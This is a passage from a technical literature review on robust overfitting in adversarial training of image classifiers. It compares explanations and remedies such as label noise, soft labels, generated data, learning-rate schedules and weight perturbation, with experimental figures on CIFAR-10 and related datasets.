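DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.5 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, with almost the same standard accuracy. Its larger gain at 16/255 may come from the cut-off, because DyART is designed to increase distances up to that radius. TRADES was nearly as robust at 8/255 and slightly more robust at 16/255, but less accurate on unmodified images. MMA and GAIRAT, which had looked better than plain adversarial training under PGD, were 9 and 15 points worse at 8/255.

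Xu and colleagues used early stopping, choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images, so these results do not show whether DyART prevents robust overfitting.

### Needlessly large margins

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the boundary farther than necessary from examples along certain adversarial directions, which reduces standard accuracy.

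Distances compete directly when examples of different classes are close together. If a network classifies both x and x′ correctly, the line between them must cross the boundary, so

d(x) + d(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖

Two images from different classes that are 10/255 apart cannot both be 8/255 from the boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in benchmark image datasets are well separated, so this limit is unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy.

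A decision boundary can separate training images well and still be in the wrong place for test images. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the loss of accuracy to overestimating the margin each training image should have, which moves the boundary too far from the training images. Standard accuracy then falls on test images but not necessarily on training images. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the loss to using the same perturbation radius, ε, for every image. As ε grows, more perturbed images cross into another class's region, especially those that started near the boundary.

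To counter this, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli added "helper" examples with deliberately wrong labels to the training data, which improved standard accuracy without reducing robustness. Existing remedies for robust overfitting tend to lower standard accuracy. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) combined such remedies with a version of the helper examples that takes little compute, which raised standard accuracy again without reducing robust accuracy.

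A single network can have margins that are too large for some examples and too small for others. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training left some images farther from the boundary than the training radius, while more than a third were almost on the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

### Training and test distances during robust overfitting

In Rice and colleagues' runs, the share of images classified correctly and more than 8/255 from the boundary grew on the training set but shrank on the test set. These shares don't show whether the average test distance fell, as it did in the studies of standard training, or rose while many test images moved to just below 8/255.

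Measuring how far both training and test images are from the decision boundary throughout robust overfitting would connect the two effects directly, but few studies have done this. Mickisch and colleagues tracked these distances for both sets during adversarial training, but only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and they did not study robust overfitting.

For training images, the closest substitute comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who recorded κ for every image during plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The number of hard-to-attack images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 30, and kept rising as robust overfitting set in. But κ cannot exceed the attack's ten steps, so it would not show whether images that already survived all ten moved farther from the boundary.

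The best evidence for test images is Lee and Chung's comparison of checkpoints, in which more images lost robustness after the best checkpoint than gained it. So the boundary moved closer to many individual test images, even if the average distance did not fall. Based on the step counts, the boundary seems to have moved away from most training images during the same phase, whereas in standard training it had moved closer to both training and test images.

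## Experiments that change the data or the labels

To test possible causes of robust overfitting, researchers removed training examples, changed their labels or added new ones, and then checked whether robust test accuracy still fell after its peak.

Most of these experiments trained a ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from this setting and give robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In four separate studies, plain adversarial training reached 47–48% at the best checkpoint and 41–42% at the last, a loss of about six points. These baselines are similar enough to compare remedies across papers.

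A remedy for robust overfitting does not necessarily reveal its cause. Robust overfitting occurs while a network keeps fitting its training images more closely, so anything that slows the fitting might prevent it.

### Removing examples with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) compared attack radii in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. At small radii, where they saw no robust overfitting, most training examples had a small loss under attack. At large radii, many had a small loss and many others a large one. To find out which group was responsible, they kept the radius at 8/255 and removed one group at a time. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed the small-loss examples, but not when they removed the large-loss ones.

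Yu, Han and colleagues removed small-loss examples from the start of training but large-loss examples only from about epoch 100, because removing those earlier made training unstable. This makes the comparison uneven. In a later study, *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective* (2023), Yu, Shi and colleagues removed small-loss examples from epoch 100 and still found much milder robust overfitting. The early start therefore does not explain why removing small-loss examples helps.

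Yu, Shi and colleagues set the threshold for "small loss" at 1.7. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so a loss of 1.7 means p = 18%. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of 2.3. The small-loss group therefore includes images the network has only partly learned, and some it still misclassifies.

The removal is also reversible. In the algorithm of Yu, Han and colleagues, an example contributes nothing to the update while its loss is below the threshold, but contributes again if its loss rises above it. This amounts to early stopping for each example separately. The experiment shows that robust overfitting depends on the network continuing to fit examples it has already partly learned, but not that anything is wrong with those examples.

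Yu, Han and colleagues also separated examples whose loss was small before epoch 100 from those whose loss became small later. The second group was mainly responsible for robust overfitting.

Since discarding examples wastes data, they developed a remedy that raises small losses instead. One version scales any loss below 1.5 up to 1.5. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.9% at both the best and last checkpoints, but under AutoAttack it was only 28.1% at the best and 26.9% at the last. As with GAIRAT, reweighting the losses made the network look robust to PGD without making it robust to stronger attacks. The other version perturbs the network's weights to raise the small losses, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.7% at the best checkpoint to 50.3% at the last.

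The weight-perturbation version slows fitting. Hameed and Buesser found that after 200 epochs of plain adversarial training, more than 40% of the training images had a loss below 0.5, meaning the network gave the correct class a probability above about 61%. With weight perturbation, the share was about 20%. The method's success is therefore consistent with almost any explanation in which close fitting causes robust overfitting.

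### Removing only the perturbations

Yu, Shi and colleagues tested whether the small-loss images or their perturbations cause robust overfitting. From epoch 100, they removed these images in one run and kept them without perturbations in another. Robust overfitting was much milder when they removed the images, but still severe when they removed only the perturbations. They found the same difference with a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-100 and with TRADES, and concluded that the images themselves cause robust overfitting.

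This conclusion is too strong. The second run used some images without their perturbations, which replaced part of adversarial training with standard training. Standard training gives a network almost no robustness at this radius, so this change alone could lower the run's robust accuracy.

In another experiment, they varied the attack radius for the small-loss images from 0 to 24/255 and kept it at 8/255 for the rest. Robust overfitting became milder as the radius grew and almost vanished above 16/255, so the perturbations affect it. However, the largest radii also reduced robust accuracy at 8/255. In the version they chose for their main comparison, robust accuracy still fell from 49.4% to 46.0%. On WideResNet-34-10, this version lost 5.8 points, compared with 6.6 for plain adversarial training.

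They also tried to produce robust overfitting on purpose. Between epochs 50 and 100, they shifted each training image in the direction opposite to an attack before applying the usual attack. As they increased the size of the shift, robust test accuracy fell much as it does in robust overfitting. Producing an effect is usually better evidence of a cause than preventing it, but this result has a simpler explanation. If the shift and the attack can each move a pixel by 8/255, the attack may do little more than undo the shift. The network would then be training against weaker and weaker attacks.

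### Training on easy or hard examples

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a result that seems to contradict the finding about small-loss examples. It compared ResNet-18s trained for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images. With PGD adversarial training, robust overfitting did not occur on the easiest images, but it did on the random ones and was more severe on the hardest. Standard training on the same subsets caused no severe overfitting.

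The two findings are compatible if the harmful examples start out hard and end up with a small loss. An image can have a large loss at epoch 90 and a small one at epoch 150 because the network memorised it in between. This would explain why the examples whose loss became small after epoch 100 mattered most in the experiments of Yu, Han and colleagues. It also fits Lee and Chung's view that robust overfitting comes from memorising images that the network cannot learn robustly.

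However, the number of such images does not by itself determine how much robustness a network loses. Lee and Chung found 5,217 of them for ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Yet in the experiments of Yu, Han and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by a similar amount in WideResNet-34-10 (6.0 points) and PreActResNet-18 (5.9 points). Perhaps a larger network has fewer images to memorise but memorises each more thoroughly.

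### Memorising one-hot labels

Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others. A perturbed image keeps the label of the original, no matter how ambiguous the perturbation makes the image.

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can memorise perturbed images. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. TRADES still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge because its gradients were unstable, not because the network was too small. It did converge when they started with the loss on unmodified images and gradually shifted to the loss on perturbed ones.

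Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that robust overfitting comes from memorising one-hot labels that are too confident for images near the decision boundary. They found no robust overfitting at small perturbation radii, where perturbed images are less ambiguous. They also found that two separately trained networks ranked the training images by loss in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.85), so which images are hard seems to depend on the dataset. Both findings fit their explanation, but they would also be expected if some images had good labels and were still hard to classify robustly.

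Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average pᵢ of the network's past predictions for each unmodified image xᵢ and adds a penalty to the loss:

pᵢ ← 0.9·pᵢ + 0.1·f(xᵢ), penalty = w·‖f(xᵢ′) − p̂ᵢ‖²

where f gives the predicted probabilities, xᵢ′ is the perturbed image, p̂ᵢ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the network has been unsure about an image, the penalty discourages it from suddenly becoming certain. Robust accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 49.6%. But the penalty also pulls the prediction for a perturbed image towards past predictions for the original, which could improve robustness even if the labels were not at fault.

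### Label noise created by the attack

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) propose a more specific mechanism, in which an attack changes an image's content, and thus the probability that it truly belongs to each class, while its label stays the same. Suppose that after perturbation, each of a group of similar cat images has a 90% chance of showing a cat. Labelling them all "cat" then amounts to mislabelling a tenth of them.

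They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, pₑ. Apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, it is

pₑ ≥ (ε/2)·(1 − q)·(σ_m/L) − (ε²/4)·σ_M

Here ε is the attack radius and q is the average probability that the labels are right for the unmodified images. L limits how quickly that probability changes with the input, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvatures. For small ε, the first term dominates, so the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. However, the proof requires the probability of the correct class to curve upwards in every direction around each image, which is impossible at a clear image where that probability is at its peak.

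Their experiments are more convincing than the bound. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran standard training on the fixed images. This training overfitted strongly at a perturbation radius of 16/255 but not on the unperturbed images, so overfitting does not require an attack that keeps adapting to the network. Random Gaussian noise with a radius of 80/255 made the task about as hard but caused no overfitting, so difficulty alone does not explain the overfitting. The remaining difference is that adversarial perturbations push images towards other classes, which the label-noise explanation requires.

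If this explanation is right, clearer images should also cause less overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang found that robust overfitting disappeared when they trained only on the images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently. This matches the result for the 10,000 easiest images.

They also tested the prediction that much longer adversarial training would show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. Standard training with many wrong labels can show the same pattern. When WRN-28-5, a Wide ResNet, was adversarially trained at a constant learning rate, its robust test error followed this pattern, falling again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error only fell and then rose, and in a small one it never rose. Robust overfitting may therefore be temporary in some large networks, but a 200-epoch run is too short to show this.

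Label noise cannot be the only cause, because proofs for simpler models produce robust overfitting without it.

### Soft labels

If one-hot labels are wrong for perturbed images, better labels should help. Dong, Liu and Shang first trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design on a mixture of the teacher's predictions and the original labels:

soft label = λ·(teacher's prediction at temperature T) + (1 − λ)·(one-hot label)

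Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature T above 1 makes its predictions less confident. The soft label is a weighted average of the teacher's prediction, with weight λ, and the true label, with weight 1 − λ. If the teacher gives a perturbed cat image 60% for cat and 40% for dog, then with λ = 0.8 the soft label is 68% cat and 32% dog. T and λ were chosen to make the soft labels fit held-out perturbed images as well as possible.

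With fixed values of T = 2 and λ = 0.5, robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 46.3%. With the fitted values, it fell from 49.1% to 48.8%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by 5.0 points with plain adversarial training, 2.2 with the fixed values and 0.1 with the fitted values. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, it fell by 1.8 points with plain adversarial training and rose by 0.1 with the fitted values.

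The table compares these results with those of the other remedies. Label smoothing softens every image's label by the same amount. Co-teaching trains two networks, each on low-loss examples selected by the other, to avoid images with wrong labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested both.

| Change to training | Study | Best (%) | Last (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yu, Han and colleagues | 48.0 | 42.1 | 5.9 |
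| Small losses multiplied | Yu, Han and colleagues | 28.1 | 26.9 | 1.2 |
| Weights perturbed to raise small losses | Yu, Han and colleagues | 50.7 | 50.3 | 0.4 |
| Stronger attack on small-loss images | Yu, Shi and colleagues | 49.4 | 46.0 | 3.4 |
| Label smoothing | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 49.0 | 44.4 | 4.6 |
| Co-teaching | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 49.6 | 48.5 | 1.1 |
| Temporal ensembling | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 50.6 | 49.6 | 1.0 |
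| Soft labels, fixed settings | Dong, Liu and Shang | 48.8 | 46.3 | 2.4 |
| Soft labels, fitted settings | Dong, Liu and Shang | 49.1 | 48.8 | 0.3 |

Two methods based on opposite diagnoses both nearly remove robust overfitting. One raises the loss of small-loss examples, while the other, co-teaching, favours those examples and discards large-loss ones. Neither method's success therefore shows that the examples it targets cause the overfitting. The label experiments are more informative. Uniform smoothing helps only a little, while labels that reflect the content of each image help a lot. Over-confidence in general thus seems less important than which images the network is confident about.

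Soft labels can also make robust overfitting worse. Lee and Chung used a network's best checkpoint as the teacher, which reduced robust overfitting in the student. When they used its last checkpoint, which had already overfitted, the student lost more robustness than it did when trained without a teacher. More robust teachers from other groups gave inconsistent results.

Lee and Chung found that the teacher's uncertainty about images the student could not learn robustly was a better predictor of success. The student has to memorise such an image to match a confident teacher, but has less to memorise if the teacher is unsure. This is more direct evidence for the role of memorisation than a single successful remedy, because changing the teacher can strengthen or weaken the effect. But teachers differ in many ways besides this uncertainty.

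### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues suggest that soft labels work by preserving features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To test this, they measured how far a network relies on such features. The score for class i is a sum over the n features in the last hidden layer:

fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ g(x)ⱼ·W[i, j]

where g(x)ⱼ is the strength of feature j and W[i, j] is its weight for class i. The n terms of this sum form an attribution vector, which records how much each feature contributes to the score. Wei and colleagues averaged these vectors over the attacked test images of each class to get a vector Aᵢ, and compared the classes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

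C[i, j] = Aᵢ·Aⱼ / (‖Aᵢ‖‖Aⱼ‖), CAS = Σ over i ≠ j of max(C[i, j], 0)

The total is called class attribution similarity (CAS). It is 0 if no two classes rely on the same features and 90 if all ten classes rely on the same features in the same proportions.

In the main run, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. CAS fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last. CAS also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, in ℓ₂ adversarial training, and in a vision transformer. With soft labels from a teacher, both CAS and robust accuracy changed little between the best and last checkpoints. In standard training, CAS was low and barely changed late in the run.

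One-hot labels penalise shared features because these also raise the scores of wrong classes. Suppose a car image scores 4 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for frog, and the wheels contribute 2 points each to the car and truck scores. The network gives car a probability of 87% and truck 12%, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from truck. If the network stops using the wheels and gets all 4 points for car from features that only cars have, the truck score drops to 0 and the probability of car rises to 96%. This lowers the training loss, but the network no longer uses the wheels to rule out frogs when an attack hides the other features. With a soft label that gave truck 12%, ignoring the wheels would not lower the loss.

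Wei and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with three classes. Above a certain attack radius, minimising the robust loss discards shared features by setting their weight to zero, although a positive weight would give higher robust accuracy. Label smoothing raises that radius. But the proof assumes unlimited data, so it does not distinguish training examples from test examples and does not explain why robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images.

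CAS also doesn't track robustness throughout training. It was lower at the last checkpoint than at epoch 10 (9.0 compared with 16.7), but robust accuracy was higher (42.5% compared with 36.9%), so the network had become more robust while relying less on shared features. The fall in CAS after its peak could also result from lost robustness, since Wei and colleagues measured CAS on attacked test images. A better test would preserve the shared features without changing the labels and check whether robust overfitting still occurs.

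### Mislabelled examples in standard training

Wrong labels can reduce distances to the decision boundary in standard training too. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, analyses experiments first published in *The Missing Margin* (Theunissen, Mouton and Davel, 2023). The three researchers trained fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Some networks trained on the original data, some on data with random wrong labels (20% of the images for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10), and some on data with the same share of images replaced by Gaussian noise. The researchers then searched for the boundary point nearest to each of 10,000 training images.

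Wrong labels in the training set made the average distance to the boundary much smaller, even for the correctly labelled images. Replacing images with noise had little effect on this distance for the remaining images, especially in large networks.

A likely reason is that a mislabelled image often lies close to correctly labelled images of the same kind, and the boundary has to pass between them. A noise image lies far from all other images, so fitting it barely affects the boundary elsewhere. To test this, Mouton compared each image's distance to the boundary with its distance to the nearest image with a different label. The second distance accounted for only 17% of the variation in the first on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10, so closeness to differently labelled images is at best part of the explanation.

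On MNIST, the networks with wrong labels trained for 1,000 epochs and the others for 100, because wrong labels take longer to fit. Since distances can shrink during standard training, the extra epochs might account for some of the difference. The CIFAR-10 networks all trained for 500 epochs, so that result does not have this problem.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that as the share of wrong labels grew, adversarial error rose sharply while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. In a simplified version of MNIST where the network could not memorise the wrong labels, both errors stayed low. The increase in error therefore came from memorising the wrong labels, not merely from their presence in the data.

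Fitting wrong labels can thus bring the boundary closer without adversarial training, so it may contribute to both robust overfitting and shrinking margins. But margins can also shrink when the network isn't fitting wrong labels. In Wu and Yu's experiment with zeros and ones, the average distance to the boundary fell even though a flat boundary could separate the two digits perfectly.

### Augmented and generated images

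More varied training data should make memorisation harder. Ordinary augmentation reduces robust overfitting but does not remove it, as Rice and colleagues found with cutout and mixup. Yu, Shi and colleagues targeted small-loss images, transforming them repeatedly until few enough in each batch still had a small loss. With this method, robust accuracy still fell by 4.0 points, from 48.5% to 44.4%, compared with 6.1 points for their baseline, and each epoch took about eight times as long.

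Adding new images helps more. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, the best robust accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and robust accuracy showed no clear decline after that peak.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it added no outside data. They report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting and narrowed the gap between standard and robust accuracy. Their largest network, WRN-70-16, reached 65.5% robust accuracy with one million generated images and 70.7% with 50 million, although the 50-million run also lasted five times as long and used larger batches. The previous record without outside data was 66.1%.

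Their sampling scheme may explain why memorisation is less of a problem. In the run with 50 million images, each epoch used 10,000 original and 40,000 generated images. Over 2,000 epochs, the network trained on each generated image fewer than two times on average, but on each original image about 400 times. The original images were therefore repeated twice as often as in the main run of Rice and colleagues, where robust overfitting was severe. This means that repeating images many times doesn't cause robust overfitting if most of each batch is new.

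Other differences may have contributed. Wang and colleagues averaged the network's weights over training, which can itself reduce robust overfitting. For the set of one million images, they kept only the 20% of generated images that an ordinary classifier scored highest. These images were probably less ambiguous than average, and Dong, Liu and Shang found that unambiguous images cause less overfitting. But the larger sets gave even better results without this filtering.

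### The strongest current models

The strongest models use the same approach. Brau and colleagues reported the record robust accuracy of 74% in 2026, using 300 million generated images, six times as many as Wang and colleagues used. Rankings list only one robust accuracy for each model, so they don't show whether it was higher earlier in training. If Wang and colleagues' result holds for larger sets, these models should have little robust overfitting.

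Robust overfitting remains common when networks train on the original dataset alone. In experiments by Yan and colleagues in 2026, all five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual optimiser lost between 2 and 9 points of robust accuracy after their best checkpoint. Generating enough images to prevent this is practical for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, but takes far more computation for large photographs.

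## Experiments that change the optimiser, the attacker or the weights

Changes that leave the training data alone also affect robust overfitting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with and without the usual drop in the learning rate. With a constant rate, robust test accuracy levelled off and stayed there until the end of the run. Whenever they lowered the rate, robust test accuracy immediately began to fall.

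### Adversarial training as a game

Wang, Li and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between two algorithms. The trainer updates the weights to lower the loss, and the attacker, PGD, perturbs the images to raise it. At a high learning rate the trainer cannot fit every perturbed image, so the two stay in balance. A lower rate lets the trainer bend the decision boundary around individual images and memorise them along with their perturbations.

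To check this, they saved the perturbed training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards on the same images. Without a drop in the learning rate, the later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly. After a drop, the later checkpoints classified most of them correctly, but robustness on test images did not improve.

Memorisation alone would explain why test robustness stops rising, but not why it falls. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the fall to non-robust features, which are patterns that a small perturbation can change. Suppose an attack adds a faint dog-like texture to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. To fit this image after the learning rate drops, the network may learn to treat that texture as a sign of a cat. An attack on a test image of a dog can then add more dog-like texture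 to make the network classify it as a cat.

If this is right, the more often the network mistook class A for class B on training images before the learning rate drop, the more its mistakes of B for A on test images should increase afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues found this correlation, which grew steadily after the drop and stayed near zero without one. The confusion matrix, which records how often the network mistakes each class for each other class, also became more symmetric. Both results fit other explanations too, because fitting a cat image that looks like a dog pushes the decision boundary into dog territory whatever the reason the network fits it. More specific evidence is that successful attacks on test images contained less and less of the class that the network mistook them for. The researchers also added non-robust features to the training images. Stronger features caused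 a larger fall in test robustness, and the fall was much milder without a drop in the learning rate.

They then varied the strength of the optimiser and the attack. Dividing the learning rate by larger factors, up to 20, made robust overfitting steadily worse. Strengthening the attack also made overfitting worse up to an ℓ∞ radius of about 10/255, but beyond that radius overfitting lessened. Their explanation is that a weak attack leaves the network little to memorise and a very strong one is too hard to memorise. The smaller drops in accuracy that Wei and colleagues measured at 12/255 and 16/255 fit this pattern, although the drops hardly changed as a share of the best accuracy.

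Robust overfitting can also occur without a drop in the learning rate. In the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, robust test error rose before the first drop. Dong, Liu and Shang saw it rise in a large network that they trained at a constant learning rate for more than 1,000 epochs. An apparent balance over 200 epochs may therefore just be slow memorisation.

### Attacks that become harder to learn from

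Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, trained a network adversarially, saved checkpoints along the way and used each checkpoint to perturb all the training and test images once. For each checkpoint, they then trained a new network from scratch on the fixed, perturbed training images, using standard training without an attacker, and tested it on the perturbed test images.

On CIFAR-10, the test error of these new networks rose from 3.6% for attacks from the 80th checkpoint to 23.9% for attacks from the 120th, just as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 49%. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where robust overfitting began earlier, it rose from 21.7% at the 20th checkpoint to 38.5% at the 60th. On MNIST there was no robust overfitting, and the error stayed low throughout.

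The new networks trained without an attacker, so part of the difficulty must lie in the perturbed images themselves. The early error of 3.6% is as low as that of standard training on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. PGD uses the true label to choose each perturbation, so early perturbations may form regular patterns that reveal the label to a new network. If so, some of the later rise in error comes from the patterns becoming less regular rather than the images becoming more ambiguous.

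Tian and Mao attribute the rise to a property of the attack that they call local dispersion. Let Q(x′) be the point where PGD ends up when it starts from x′ and stays within radius ε of the image x. The local dispersion at x is

γ(x) = average of ‖Q(x + ρ) − Q(x + ρ′)‖²

where ρ and ρ′ are independent random perturbations of size at most ε in every coordinate. If every start leads to the same end point, as it does for a two-class linear classifier given enough steps, the dispersion is zero. If an image had one coordinate and half the starts ended at x + ε and half at x − ε, two random starts would end 2ε apart half the time, so the dispersion would be 2ε². High dispersion means that an attack can send two nearly identical images in different directions, so learning from one helps less with the other.

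On the test images, dispersion rose during adversarial training, as did the error of the new networks. The perturbations also became shorter in ℓ₂ norm while their directions spread out. Tian and Mao suspect that the decision boundary becomes more complex as the network memorises perturbed images, so the shortest way across it varies from point to point.

They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss for the new networks. For a loss with Lipschitz constant β, m training images and d pixel values per image, the bound is

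gap ≤ (2β/√m)·√(average γ) + 2β√d·ε/√m + a term that depends on neither γ nor ε

Since no coordinate can move by more than ε, γ is at most 2dε². Raising dispersion from zero to its maximum therefore multiplies the sum of the first two terms by at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, while the measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. Dispersion may well contribute, but the bound does not account for an increase of that size.

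Increasing the weight decay reduced both the gap between training and test robustness and the error of the new networks, and decreasing it raised both. This is stronger evidence that the two quantities are linked than their joint rise in a single run, though it doesn't show which causes the other.

### Flat and sharp losses

A different explanation concerns the shape of the training loss as a function of the weights. The loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise it, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured this by moving the weights w along a random direction d:

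g(α) = ρ(w + αd)

where ρ is the average loss on attacked images and α sets the distance. They scaled d to the size of the weights in each filter. Without this step, multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 would change the measured sharpness but not a single prediction. They also ran a fresh attack at every value of α, because reusing attacks on the original network underestimates the loss of the shifted one.

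In a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The loss landscape was flat until then and grew sharper afterwards, while the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets widened to 41 percentage points (84% against 43%). The same happened with other networks and datasets, in the ℓ₂ norm and with smoother learning-rate schedules. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) also linked robust overfitting to sharpness, using separate measures for average and worst-case changes to the weights.

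Wu, Xia and Wang then trained for flatness directly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images:

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖v‖ ≤ c‖w‖ in every layer

For each batch, the method attacks the images, then shifts the weights one step in a direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and undoes the shift before applying the update. With c between 0.005 and 0.01, this adds about 8% to the training time. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for a PreActResNet-18.

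| Dataset and norm | Plain, best → last (%) | AWP, best → last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.4 → 44.5 | 59.1 → 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.8 → 44.4 | 55.4 → 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.2 → 20.8 | 30.7 → 30.3 |
| SVHN, ℓ₂ | 66.9 → 65.0 | 72.6 → 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 69.2 → 65.9 | 72.7 → 72.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ₂ | 41.3 → 35.3 | 45.6 → 44.7 |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) nearly eliminated robust overfitting on both CIFAR datasets. On SVHN in the ℓ₂ norm, it improved robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints, but accuracy fell more between them than in training without AWP.

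A flatter loss goes with a smaller gap between training and test robustness, but not necessarily with higher test robustness. Among the methods that Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the most robust network, because training stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. Very strong weight perturbations also gave the flattest loss but a less robust network.

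Their theoretical argument for AWP also has a weak point. It relies on a bound in which the gap depends on how much random noise in the weights raises the loss on average. But when they trained with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations, small amounts had no effect, and amounts large enough to flatten the loss kept the network from fitting its training data. Hameed and Buesser's measurements showed that perturbing the weights slows fitting, and AWP may prevent robust overfitting for that reason instead.

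### Averaging and reweighting the weights

Averaging the weights that a network passes through during training is a cheaper way to reach flatter regions. After every update, the averaged weights φ move slightly towards the current weights θ:

φ ← rφ + (1 − r)θ, with r just below 1

Wang, Li and colleagues based their remedy, ReBAT, on this average. It uses a smaller drop in the learning rate and penalises the current network when its predictions on attacked images differ from those of the averaged network. A second version, ReBAT++, also strengthens the attack after the drop. They compared both with earlier remedies on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies below are measured against AutoAttack, and the last column gives the PreActResNet-18's accuracy on unmodified images at the end of training. Distillation here means training on other networks' soft predictions.

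| Method | PreActResNet-18, best → last (%) | WideResNet-34-10, best → last (%) | Standard accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.5 → 42.3 | 51.9 → 45.9 | 84.7 |
| Weight averaging | 49.9 → 43.8 | 52.7 → 46.3 | 84.9 |
| Averaging and distillation | 49.8 → 49.4 | 53.6 → 53.6 | 84.5 |
| AWP | 50.1 → 49.9 | 53.3 → 53.4 | 80.6 |
| ReBAT | 51.1 → 51.2 | 54.8 → 54.8 | 81.9 |
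| ReBAT++ | 51.5 → 51.4 | 54.8 → 54.9 | 78.9 |

Averaging alone raised the peak but did not prevent the decline, because the average eventually follows the current network as it deteriorates. Adding distillation stopped the decline almost completely. ReBAT's penalty works in a similar way, by giving the network soft targets in addition to the one-hot labels, so its success supports the label explanations about as well as the game explanation.

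With CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, ReBAT improved with longer training, from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500. Weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.1 points over the same period.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, Huang and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed average with a learned one. From epoch 100 they recorded how the weights changed over four successive stretches of 400 batches. They multiplied each change by a coefficient between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the robust loss on 1,000 held-out images. A finer version learns separate coefficients for different blocks of layers. With a PreActResNet-18, it reached 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 47.4% for early stopping and 48.6% for weight averaging. With a WideResNet-34-10, the three figures were 53.9%, 51.8% and 52.3%.

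Huang and colleagues report that this method prevents robust overfitting completely, and they attribute the result to the flatter loss it reaches. But the coefficients start at zero, and if no recent change helps on the held-out images, they can stay at zero and leave the weights where they were. The method therefore includes a form of early stopping, which would prevent much of the overfitting whether or not flatness matters.

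### Sharpness that falls during adversarial training

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, found the opposite trend in sharpness. They defined sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For a loss λw²/2 with a single weight, the sharpness is λ, and a gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01, the steps shrink the size of w if λ is below 2/η = 200 and increase it if λ is above 200. In standard training, sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

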